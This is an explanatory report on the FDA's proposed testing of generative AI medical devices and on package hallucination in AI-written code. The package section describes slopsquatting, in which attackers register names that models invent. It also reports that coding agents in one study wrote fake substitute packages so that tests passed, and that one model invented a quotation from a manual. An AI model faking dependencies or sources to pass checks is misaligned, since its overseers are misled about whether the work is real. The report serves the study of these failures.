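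The argument for an exam starts with the difficulty of testing AI that accepts open-ended input. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA accepts that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing of a representative sample. Medical boards cannot test a doctor on every patient the doctor will meet either, so they test a selection of skills, require supervised practice and check again later.

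An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because human abilities tend to go together, and someone who can interpret a heart tracing can almost certainly count tablets. The analogy with language models is weak because their abilities are less predictably linked. Command R+ did well on exam questions but scored zero on the Alice puzzle. In Bean's trial, models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases by themselves but were of little help to the people who used them. An exam for AI therefore has to cover skills that a medical board would take for granted, and a good score on one part is weak evidence about the others.

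### Two measures of risk

The exam's difficulty would depend on the product's risk, which the FDA would judge by two factors. The first is how independently the software acts. From least to most independent, it could give information that leaves the decision open, give information that directs someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act fully autonomously. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

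Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the details. Four of the FDA examples it reports show how the axes work together.

| Function | Independence | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises | Limited |
| Telling a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care | Advises | Severe |
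| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Less severe |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Severe |

The FDA would look at what an output does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. Advice to patients might rank higher than the same advice to clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency has a similar concern about generalists who use a tool meant for specialists. A conversation can begin with general information and become more directive, so testers would have to follow whole conversations.

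In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. On this reading, a supervised product is less likely to cause harm because a clinician can stop its mistakes, but how much less likely depends on the clinician. In Biro's experiment, doctors missed about two thirds of the errors in drafted messages, so supervision of that quality would prevent only about a third of the harm. The FDA would do better to ask for a measured detection rate than to assume that a supervised product is much safer.

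Covington notes that the paper does not explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III.

### Ten subjects

The exam, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would consist of large-scale tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and each maker would use those that fit its product's intended use and risk.

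| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Prompt escalation, without sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without needless refusals |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated evidence |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
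| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions and a full list of possible diagnoses |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Dosing, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, no coercion |
| Generalizability | Reproducibility | Stable answers across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Results by dialect, accent, literacy and demographic group |
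| Agentic conduct | Planning and use of tools | Noticing tool errors, pausing for approval before irreversible steps |

Makers would test the finished product, not the language model alone. If a product sends its sums to a calculator, the calculator counts too.

The markers would have to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same condition to a language model that marks the answers. Innolitics, which has argued for this kind of automatic marking since 2024, suggests checking such a model against human experts on perhaps 1,000 answers and then using it to mark the rest.

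How much an automatic judge helps depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose a product gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge classifies both good and bad answers correctly 95% of the time. It will flag 95 of the wrong answers and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, for a total of 590, nearly six times the true number of errors. If people then review those 590, they will find 95 of the 100 errors by reading about 6% of the answers. An automatic judge is therefore a good way to find errors, but its score alone could not establish that a product gets fewer than 1 in 100 answers wrong.

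The FDA is also considering shared tests, perhaps run by outside organisations, instead of a separate test set from every maker. Reviewers could then compare products directly. But public questions can end up in a model's training data, and they become uninformative once most products pass. Medical boards keep their questions secret and replace them regularly, and someone would have to pay for the same work on a shared AI exam.

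### Calibration, calculation and reproducibility

To test calibration, an examiner can sort answers into groups by the confidence the product states and compare that confidence with the results. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |a_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, a_b is the share that were right and c_b is the average stated confidence. Suppose a product gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, of which 570 are right, and 400 at 80% confidence, of which 240 are right. The first group is perfectly calibrated, and the second is right only 60% of the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 8 percentage points.

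This average hides the 20-point gap in the second group. A product can also have a low calibration error without helping a doctor decide which answers to check. For example, a product that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time has an error of zero. An examiner would therefore also have to measure whether the product defers on the questions it would get wrong. Because the FDA would count needless refusals as failures under another element, a maker could not pass by having its product decline every difficult question. This combination is close to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend, though the FDA has not set any penalties.

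Quantitative analysis is easier to mark. The invented patient in this example is an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kilograms, or 132 pounds, and needs enoxaparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The treatment dose is 1 milligram per kilogram twice a day, or once a day if the kidneys clear less than 30 millilitres of blood a minute. Doctors usually estimate clearance in women with the formula

clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine)

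If her blood creatinine is 1.6 milligrams per decilitre, her clearance is about 27, so she should get 60 milligrams once a day. A product that reads her weight as 132 kilograms would calculate a clearance of about 58 and recommend 132 milligrams twice a day. Because the unit error affects both the clearance and the dose, the daily total would be 264 milligrams, more than four times the correct amount. A check for implausible values may not catch the error, because some patients do weigh 132 kilograms. The examiner would have to include cases in which one part of the record contradicts another, such as a recent weight recorded in different units.

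To measure reproducibility, testers would repeat each question, reword it and change the order of the information. The FDA would have to decide whether to average the results or require a correct answer on every run. That decision could determine which products pass, since even leading models scored lower on Humanity's First Exam when they had to answer every question in a family of questions correctly. Testers would also have to judge reproducibility together with accuracy, because a product that recommends the same wrong dose every time is reproducible.

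### Clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that an exam may not predict what happens in a clinic, so a second stage would follow. Innolitics lists five forms of this "clinical confirmation", ordered by increasing rigor and patient exposure. The last column gives an example of what each form could miss.

| Form | What happens | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product processes inputs from past patients | Questions that the product would have needed to ask |
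| Shadow deployment | The product runs in a working clinic, but nobody acts on its output | Users who misread or over-trust the output |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Symptoms that real patients leave out |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the output in real cases | Fluent errors that clinicians overlook |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow the product in planned use, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

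Testing of low-risk products might stop at the first or second form, and the FDA does not expect a prospective study in every case. For a product meant for the public, Bean's results are a good reason to require testing with real users.

Many medical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing AI with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The median standard is easier to pass because half of clinicians already meet it, and the result depends on whether the group consists of specialists or generalists. Digital Health Insights, a health technology publication, raises the question of what "good enough" should mean for AI when human clinicians face no fixed limit on mistakes.

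A comparison with clinicians also needs many cases. Suppose clinicians make a serious error in a share p of cases, and the maker wants to show that its product is not worse by more than a margin d. With 5% significance and an 80% chance of success if the two are equally good, each group needs about

n = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

cases. If p is 5% and d is two percentage points, n is about 1,470 for the product and the same for the clinicians. A product with an error rate just under 7% would still be within the margin, although it would make nearly 40% more serious errors than the clinicians. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number of cases to nearly 5,900 per group. The FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes, and Lenz expects this to be the main difficulty, because the five forms themselves all have precedents with other devices.

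### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA asks in the paper whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once it is on sale. Makers might repeat the exam at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The agency also asks whether software agents could do some of the supervision.

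Innolitics strongly favours the trade. A premarket study covers one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and a small company has to pay for it before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues through every later version and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells this kind of work and asked the FDA for the same trade at the 2024 meeting, but its point about versions is sound.

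The main argument against the trade is that errors in a test harm nobody, while errors after sale reach patients. Imagine a chatbot that passes 300 tests without a dangerous error, which puts its error rate below about 1 in 100. Its true rate is 1 in 200, and it goes on sale and has 10,000 conversations a day. It will then give about 350 dangerous answers a week. If clinicians review 100 random conversations a week and recognise every error, the chance that they see at least one in a given week is

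1 − (1 − 1/200)^100 ≈ 39%

so they will need about two and a half weeks on average to find the first, by which time the chatbot will have given nearly 900 dangerous answers. If they recognise only half the errors, the wait rises to about four and a half weeks. Limiting the product to 1,000 conversations a day at first, with the same number of reviews, would cut the number of dangerous answers by 90%. The trade is much easier to defend if sales grow only as evidence accumulates.

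Monitoring may also fail to detect problems. In NHS England's Airlock test, the automatic judge did not detect a made-up disease in the patient notes. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's interest in monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Lenz points out that the FDA offered a similar trade in earlier guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

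### A confidential file on the underlying model

Most device makers will build on another company's language model and know little about it. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily send the agency a "Foundation Model Device Master File". Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications, with the developer's permission, without seeing its contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the file resembles those that makers of drug capsules submit to protect their recipes.

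According to Innolitics, the file might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its safeguards and the developer's commitments to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to test its own product.

The commitment to announce updates would probably be the most useful part, since a change to the underlying model can alter a certified product without its maker's knowledge. But the FDA notes that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Medical products are a small part of their business, and a voluntary file would mean more work and possibly more liability.

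A maker can also look for changes itself. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a fixed test every night. This would reveal a large drop in quality, but not a small one. If a product's failure rate on 500 questions rose from 1% to 2%, the expected number of failures would rise from five to ten, but an unchanged product could easily fail eight or nine by chance. The method Chauvin and colleagues used, which tracks the probabilities of individual tokens, is better at showing that a model has changed, though not whether it has become worse. A maker could repeat the full exam whenever the token check detects a change.

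### What doctors, companies, patients and lawyers want

The public could comment until 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 submissions with competing advice.

Doctors and hospitals were most concerned about who is responsible when a product fails. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance because they are best able to evaluate their products. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework ten days after the deadline. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticises indemnification clauses, the contract terms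 that decide who pays if a patient sues.

The providers have a good argument where errors are rare, because a developer can collect reports from every clinic, while a single doctor may never see the same error twice. A developer that counts a doctor's review as a safety measure in its application benefits from that review, so it would be unfair for the contract to make the doctor fully liable for a missed error. But doctors with no responsibility would have less reason to read the output carefully, which supports the AMA's decision to divide responsibility.

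Business groups worried about the burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid's two axes in principle but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing products on them. Without these, two makers could describe similar products differently. The Chamber also opposes sharp boundaries on the grid, because companies would then design products to fall just inside a boundary instead of reducing the risk. It does not want the FDA to treat a product as riskier just because patients use it, and it argues that the grid should guide what evidence is needed but not decide a product's class or route to market.

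The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, humanlike ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and a clear account of where the product is unreliable. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since the FDA's elements include both tasks and the agency would choose elements by intended use. The Chamber's wording is still better, because a certificate of "competency" could encourage users to trust a product on questions it was never tested on.

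Patient advocates and ethicists want broader oversight and more monitoring. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that regulators should watch AI companions and chatbots more closely even if their makers do not market them for health. In an earlier FDA consultation, the American Hospital Association (2025) called for risk-based measurement standards for vendors to follow after sale, and warned that existing rules do not fully account for hallucinations and gradual changes in a model's performance.

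Lenz, who works at a law firm, sees a more basic gap in the FDA's paper, which does not explain how to write requirements for software whose answers vary. A device maker normally writes down what its product must do and derives the pass mark from that. If a thermometer must be accurate to a tenth of a degree, for example, the test is whether its readings are that accurate. Without such requirements, a pass mark of, say, 95% would have no clear basis.

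Risk management under ISO 14971 offers a partial solution. Suppose a maker will accept at most one serious injury in 100,000 conversations and has evidence that one dangerous answer in 50 leads to such an injury. Dangerous answers must then occur in no more than 1 in 2,000 conversations, and by the rule of three, about 6,000 tests without a dangerous answer would support that limit. A reviewer may dispute the accepted injury rate or the one-in-50 estimate, but can at least see both.

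Lawyers also question whether the FDA can adopt the plan without new legislation. Lenz thinks the exam and clinical confirmation seem to fit existing procedures, but the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Arnold & Porter also considers it unresolved whether legislation is needed. The FDA can already require specific tests and some surveillance as special controls for a new type of class II device, so it could probably try parts of the plan on a single De Novo application first.

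### Products outside the exam

The FDA has already given some generative AI products breakthrough designation. Buyers could mistake this status for approval, but it does not permit a company to sell its product. The designation is for devices that might treat or diagnose serious conditions better than existing ones, and their makers get faster advice and priority in review. According to MedTech Dive, the designated products include separate tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and a tool from Modella AI that analyses pathology images together with clinical data.

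Companies in the TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot can supply products to patients without premarket authorization while they collect data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. The pilot resembles the proposal to trade evidence before sale for evidence after it, but taking part does not count as authorization, and the FDA has not found these products safe and effective.

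Many other companies design their products to stay outside device rules. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to an over-the-counter glucose sensor. The feature analyses users' data and gives personal wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said the feature did not require a submission to the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work, and that nobody wants to go first.

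General-purpose chatbots also fall outside the FDA's oversight, even though people ask them about symptoms and use them for emotional support. At a second advisory meeting, in November 2025, experts raised concerns about people using them for mental health care. A demanding exam could make this problem worse if it applied only to companies that say their product has a medical purpose. A maker could then avoid the exam by describing the same product as a wellness tool, and patients would use it untested.

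### Supervised practice in the UK and Utah

Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said in an FDA press release that the eventual approach could be a model for regulators around the world. Other regulators have begun with supervised practice. In the UK, the MHRA's Airlock examined a few products in depth, with measures suited to each. The regulator learned a good deal about how particular safeguards fail, but because the measures differed, nobody can use the results to rank the products, as they could with a common exam.

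Utah has gone further and let AI prescribe. It first allowed an AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. The AMA's John Whyte wrote in an article about autonomous prescribing in the state that physicians must be able to trust that such systems "have been rigorously evaluated" (quoted in Henry, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). In a second pilot, which began on 5 October, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

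Under the terms Becker's reported, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI makes them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The product would fall near the antibiotic for strep throat on the FDA's grid, with high independence and fairly limited harm. The short list of treatments rules out the worst hallucinations, because ordinary software can reject any drug that is not on it. The AI can still misjudge a rash, overlook an allergy or rely on wrong information from a patient.

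If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. After 500 cases without an error, the bound falls to about 0.6%. That would be reasonable evidence against frequent mistakes but weak evidence against rare ones, since an AI that made a serious error in 1 case in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of making none in 500 cases.

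The bound also assumes that the physicians recognise every error. If they caught only one error in three, as in Biro's experiment, 500 cases with no errors found would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 56. Some harms, such as a reaction that develops after weeks of use, may not be visible when the physician reviews the decision.

The evidence is weakest for small groups of patients. For example, doctors usually avoid prescribing retinoid acne creams during pregnancy. If 2% of patients were pregnant, the first 500 would include about ten. Even if all ten decisions were correct, the error rate for pregnant patients could be up to 26%. Utah would need either many more cases or separate tests with pregnant patients before it relaxed the review for them.

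## Software packages that do not exist

In programming, a computer can detect some hallucinations without an expert's help. The clearest example is a call to a software library that nobody has published, because anyone can look up the name. Invented names are still a security risk, and the checks that catch them miss other faults in the same code.

### Packages and registries

A package is a bundle of code published for others to reuse, for example to read spreadsheets or encrypt files. Public registries store packages and give each one a unique name. The main registries are PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. A programmer lists the packages a project needs in a file called a manifest, and a program called a package manager downloads them from the registry.

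If a model recommends a package that is not in the registry, the download fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But an attacker can register the missing name and publish malicious code under it, an attack security researchers call slopsquatting. According to Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. To find names to register, an attacker can ask popular models thousands of programming questions and collect the package names they invent. Churilov estimates that this search costs about $1,160. The next programmer who follows the model's advice sees no error, and the malicious code can run as soon as the package installs.

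### How often models invent packages

The standard measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, responding to questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and exercises based on the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They then checked each name against complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

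Of the 2.23 million packages the models mentioned, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. Few of the invented Python names looked like typing errors, since only 13% were within two characters of a real name.

An invented package name is most useful to an attacker if it keeps coming up. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. As with invented medical terms, always choosing the most probable token would therefore not solve the problem.

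The team tried three remedies on two small open models. Retrieval added the names of relevant real packages to the prompt. In self-checking, the model checked whether each package it had named was valid and tried again if one was not. Fine-tuning trained the model further on earlier answers with the invented names removed.

| Remedy | Invented packages, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented packages, CodeLlama 7B |
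|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented package names the most, but it also made the models worse at writing code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, the share that DeepSeek Coder solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, because the model classified most package names as valid, including ones it had made up.

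Later work suggests some caution about both the rates and the remedies. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that earlier methods counted modules such as `math` as invented packages because they come with Python and do not appear on PyPI. This raised Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. In their tests on eight small models and four programming languages, retrieval reduced invented packages in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. They also measured whether the remaining suggestions were useful, because a model that recommends no packages invents none. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model generates them and aims to eliminate invented ones entirely.

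### Newer models and real registrations

In April 2026 Churilov ran the prompts from the 2024 study on five newer models without tools: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. OpenAI's models had about the same rate two years earlier, but the one open model, DeepSeek, no longer lagged behind the others. The first versions of the paper gave higher rates, partly because Churilov had counted some correct code as wrong, such as `import yaml`, which is the right way to import a package called PyYAML.

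All five models invented 104 names in common, so one malicious package could reach customers of several AI companies. The registries block only some of these names. About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented had been registered. At least one of those 25 packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may be harmless, since security researchers also register names to keep attackers from using them.

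About 3% of answers contained an invented package, and about 1% of invented names were later registered. If the registered names came up as often as the other invented names, roughly 3 answers in 10,000 would recommend a package that a stranger had registered under an invented name. A company whose programmers made 100,000 requests a year would see about 30 such answers. Most might do no harm, but a single malicious package can compromise a whole product.

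### Requests that cannot be met

Users can also supply the invented name, which they may have misremembered or copied from another chatbot. The benchmark *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) tests whether models detect this. It contains 270 requests that no program can satisfy and 91 similar requests that a program can. Some of the impossible requests name a package that does not exist. Others set two contradictory requirements or ask for an algorithm that would violate a theorem, such as one that counts the distinct items in a stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory.

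Claude Opus 4.6 graded 6,137 responses from seventeen open-weight models, and its grades matched human grades on 94% of a sample. The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and correctly refused 31%. They gave sound answers to the remaining 15% without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. They wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 solvable requests, so general caution does not explain their correct refusals.

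Larger models did much better on some requests than on others. The table gives hallucination rates by number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model size | Impossible algorithms and conflicting requirements | Nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
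| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

One likely reason is that a model can learn a famous theorem from many textbooks and can find a contradiction by reading the request, but no textbook lists the packages that nobody has published. To recognise a plausible package name as false, the model would have to know nearly the whole registry. Otherwise, it would have to admit that its knowledge is incomplete, which programming benchmarks do little to encourage when they give no credit for declining to answer.

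The models' responses depended on how suspicious a request looked. They handled misspelled names correctly 86% of the time, but described correctly spelled fictional npm packages as real 94% of the time. The hallucination rate also varied with wording. It was 64% for requests for an example for internal documentation and 43% for requests from someone learning the language.

When asked to use the fictional npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. It hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages, but fewer than 5% of the packages it mentioned in Churilov's test were invented. Some metadata in Churilov's run named a later DeepSeek version, so the two tests may not have used the same model. Like the results from medical questions with planted falsehoods, the 54% figure is weak evidence of how often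 ordinary requests go wrong.

Dasu and colleagues tested none of the leading closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave the models they did test no tools. Their best performer, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on 23% of the impossible requests, so high rates are not inevitable even without tools. But it still accepted half of the fictional npm and Rust packages, and on 28 of all 361 requests it used up its output limit on reasoning and never answered.

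### Coding agents that can check

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it edit files, run commands and read the results. It can look up a package before using it, and if it tries to install one that doesn't exist, it gets an error it can respond to. *Slopsquatting when ai agents hallucinate malicious packages*, a report by the security vendor TrendAI, found that agents with reasoning and web search invented about half as many packages as models alone. The agents still invented packages on complex requests that called for several unfamiliar libraries.

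Evidence on the newest agents is more about outdated packages than invented ones. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 60 programming tasks that did not mention any package and ran each task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it added the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. None of the outdated versions came from PyPI or npm, where the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest release. GitHub Actions, a service for automating software builds, has no such command. There, both agents relied on memory and chose an outdated version every time.

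The study did not measure how often the agents invented a package unprompted. Its results make it plausible that invented names seldom remain when the package manager checks a registry, but this is inferred from a different error. Outdated versions also matter because they may contain security holes that a later release has fixed.

YUL, the tool that gave the paper its title, checks each package in a manifest against the registry before the agent can save the file. If a version is outdated or a package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and returns the reason to the agent. Opus then switched to the latest version in 39 of 42 cases, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. In a separate trial, Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up. Claude Code tried to add it, and YUL blocked the change.

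DeepSeek sometimes made the opposite mistake. In 9 of 30 runs on GitHub Actions it flagged YUL's suggestion as a possible attack, and once it reported that a genuine recent release did not exist. Because a model's memory can be wrong in both directions, it is better to choose versions from the registry. Makers of certified products, however, would not always want the newest version, because their test results apply to the versions they tested, so they would do better to have such a tool enforce their own approved list.

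An agent can also respond to a missing package by writing a fake one. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student project at Uppsala University, tested agents on two software projects that each needed a package the agents could not obtain. The agents had to set up each project so that its tests ran and passed. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-Plus each wrote a substitute package in all 16 runs, and the tests passed.

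Matter then explicitly banned substitutes, gave the agents a way to report the problem, and ended a run when an agent reported it. Neither model wrote a substitute in 16 further runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 17%. But the experiment does show that passing tests do not prove that a program uses the real package.

### Invented interfaces, ignored requirements and ordinary bugs

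*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the boundary between hallucinations and other faults in generated code as hard to draw. As a practical test, Dasu and colleagues propose calling a fault an ordinary bug if a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it refers to or claims, and a hallucination if the code relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true.

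Each invented example below is an attempt to write the same Python function, which should average a patient's last three glucose readings and raise an error if there are fewer than three.

An invented interface is a function or option that a real package doesn't have. Python's `statistics` module exists, but it contains no function called `rolling_mean`:

```python
import statistics

def recent_average(readings):
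    if len(readings) < 3:
        raise ValueError("Need three readings")
    return statistics.rolling_mean(readings, window=3)
```

This is a factuality error, like an invented package. Gao and colleagues note that the risk is higher with a company's private code, which rarely or never appears in the model's training data.

The next function uses only real features of Python but ignores part of the request:

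```python
def recent_average(readings):
    """Average the last three readings.
    Raises an error if there are fewer than three."""
    last = readings[-3:]
    return sum(last) / len(last)
```

Given a single reading of 190, it returns 190 instead of raising the error described in the comment. This is a faithfulness error. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) found conflicts with the user's requirements to be particularly frequent among code hallucinations. The false comment makes this one harder to notice, since a reviewer may read the comment and skip the code.

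An ordinary bug is a slip in code that is otherwise on the right track:

```python
def recent_average(readings):
    if len(readings) < 3:
        raise ValueError("Need three readings")
    last = readings[-4:-1]
    return sum(last) / 3
```

The fourth line selects the wrong readings. Given 100, 124, 128 and 115, it leaves out the newest and returns about 117 instead of the correct average, about 122. Changing the slice to `[-3:]` fixes the function.

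### What the automatic checks catch

A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and in languages such as Java it rejects calls to functions it can't find. Python doesn't check for missing functions in advance, so a call to `rolling_mean` causes an error only when the program reaches that line. A registry lookup shows whether a package exists. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.

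| Fault | Compiler | Registry lookup | Test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package that nobody has published | Yes in Java, usually not in Python | Yes | Yes, unless an agent has written a substitute |
| Invented name that an attacker has registered | No | No | Seldom, and the malicious code may already have run |
| Invented function in a real package | Yes in Java, usually not in Python | No | Only if a test reaches that line |
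| Ignored requirement | No | No | Only if a test covers the requirement |
| Ordinary bug | Only some kinds | No | Only if a test input triggers it |
| False statement in a comment or explanation | No | No | Only if a test checks the statement |

The quality of a test run depends on its inputs. If the only test of the last function used four readings of 120, the function would pass, because the average is 120 whichever three it selects. Checks that do not run the code can be weaker still. Matter cites a study of automatic software setup in which 90% of projects passed a check for missing imports that read the code without running it, but only 38% passed when the computer loaded the packages.

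The results of Dasu and colleagues indicate how much these checks can miss. Of the hallucinations, 47% involved installing, importing or calling something nonexistent, which would normally cause an error. Another 43% were code that could run but did not do what its comments or accompanying explanation claimed. Even among requests for nonexistent packages and features, 18% of hallucinations were of this second kind. In these cases, the model had written ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it, so a lookup would not find the hallucination.

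Some false claims are hard to test, even for someone who suspects they are false. One request contained the false premise that a processor always writes 64 bytes of memory in a single step. The model gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from Intel's manual to support this premise and built a shared queue that relied on it. Such a queue could pass thousands of tests and then corrupt data when two parts of a program happen to use it at the same moment.

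A lookup also doesn't show whether a real package is safe. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined changes that AI agents and people had proposed to software projects. The agents' changes to packages fixed 826 known vulnerabilities but introduced 924, while people's changes fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. A corrected version was already available in about 87% of the cases where agents introduced a vulnerability. People may have set out to repair old packages more often, which would explain part of the difference.

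For most software, an approved list of packages is the best defence against both invented and unsafe ones. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists more effective than checking that a package is in the registry, which an attacker can defeat by registering the invented name, but object that the lists need constant updating. This matters less for makers of medical software, who must keep such a list anyway under IEC 62304. If the build system downloads only packages on the list, an invented one cannot reach the product.

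An approved list does not catch ignored requirements, so someone has to derive a test or a proof from each requirement rather than from the code. If the same model writes both the function and its tests, it may omit the rule about three readings from both, and every test will pass.

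## AI-written code under the aviation software standard

Aviation has some of the strictest rules for tracing software tests back to requirements. Makers of airborne software follow DO-178C, which the US industry body RTCA published in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the same standard as ED-12C. The standard predates modern language models and deals more with how a maker checks code than with who writes it. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) describes the standard's purpose as supporting development, not explaining how to develop.

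The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its rules. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a maker may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching document.

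### Five levels

Safety engineers first work out how a failure in a piece of software would affect the aircraft. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes the scale they use, which runs from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The level determines how many objectives the maker has to meet. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells avionics testing tools. Other sources differ slightly on how many objectives must be met with independence.

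| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Statements, decisions and conditions |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statements |

Level D, for minor effects, has 26 objectives and no rule on code coverage. Level E has none.

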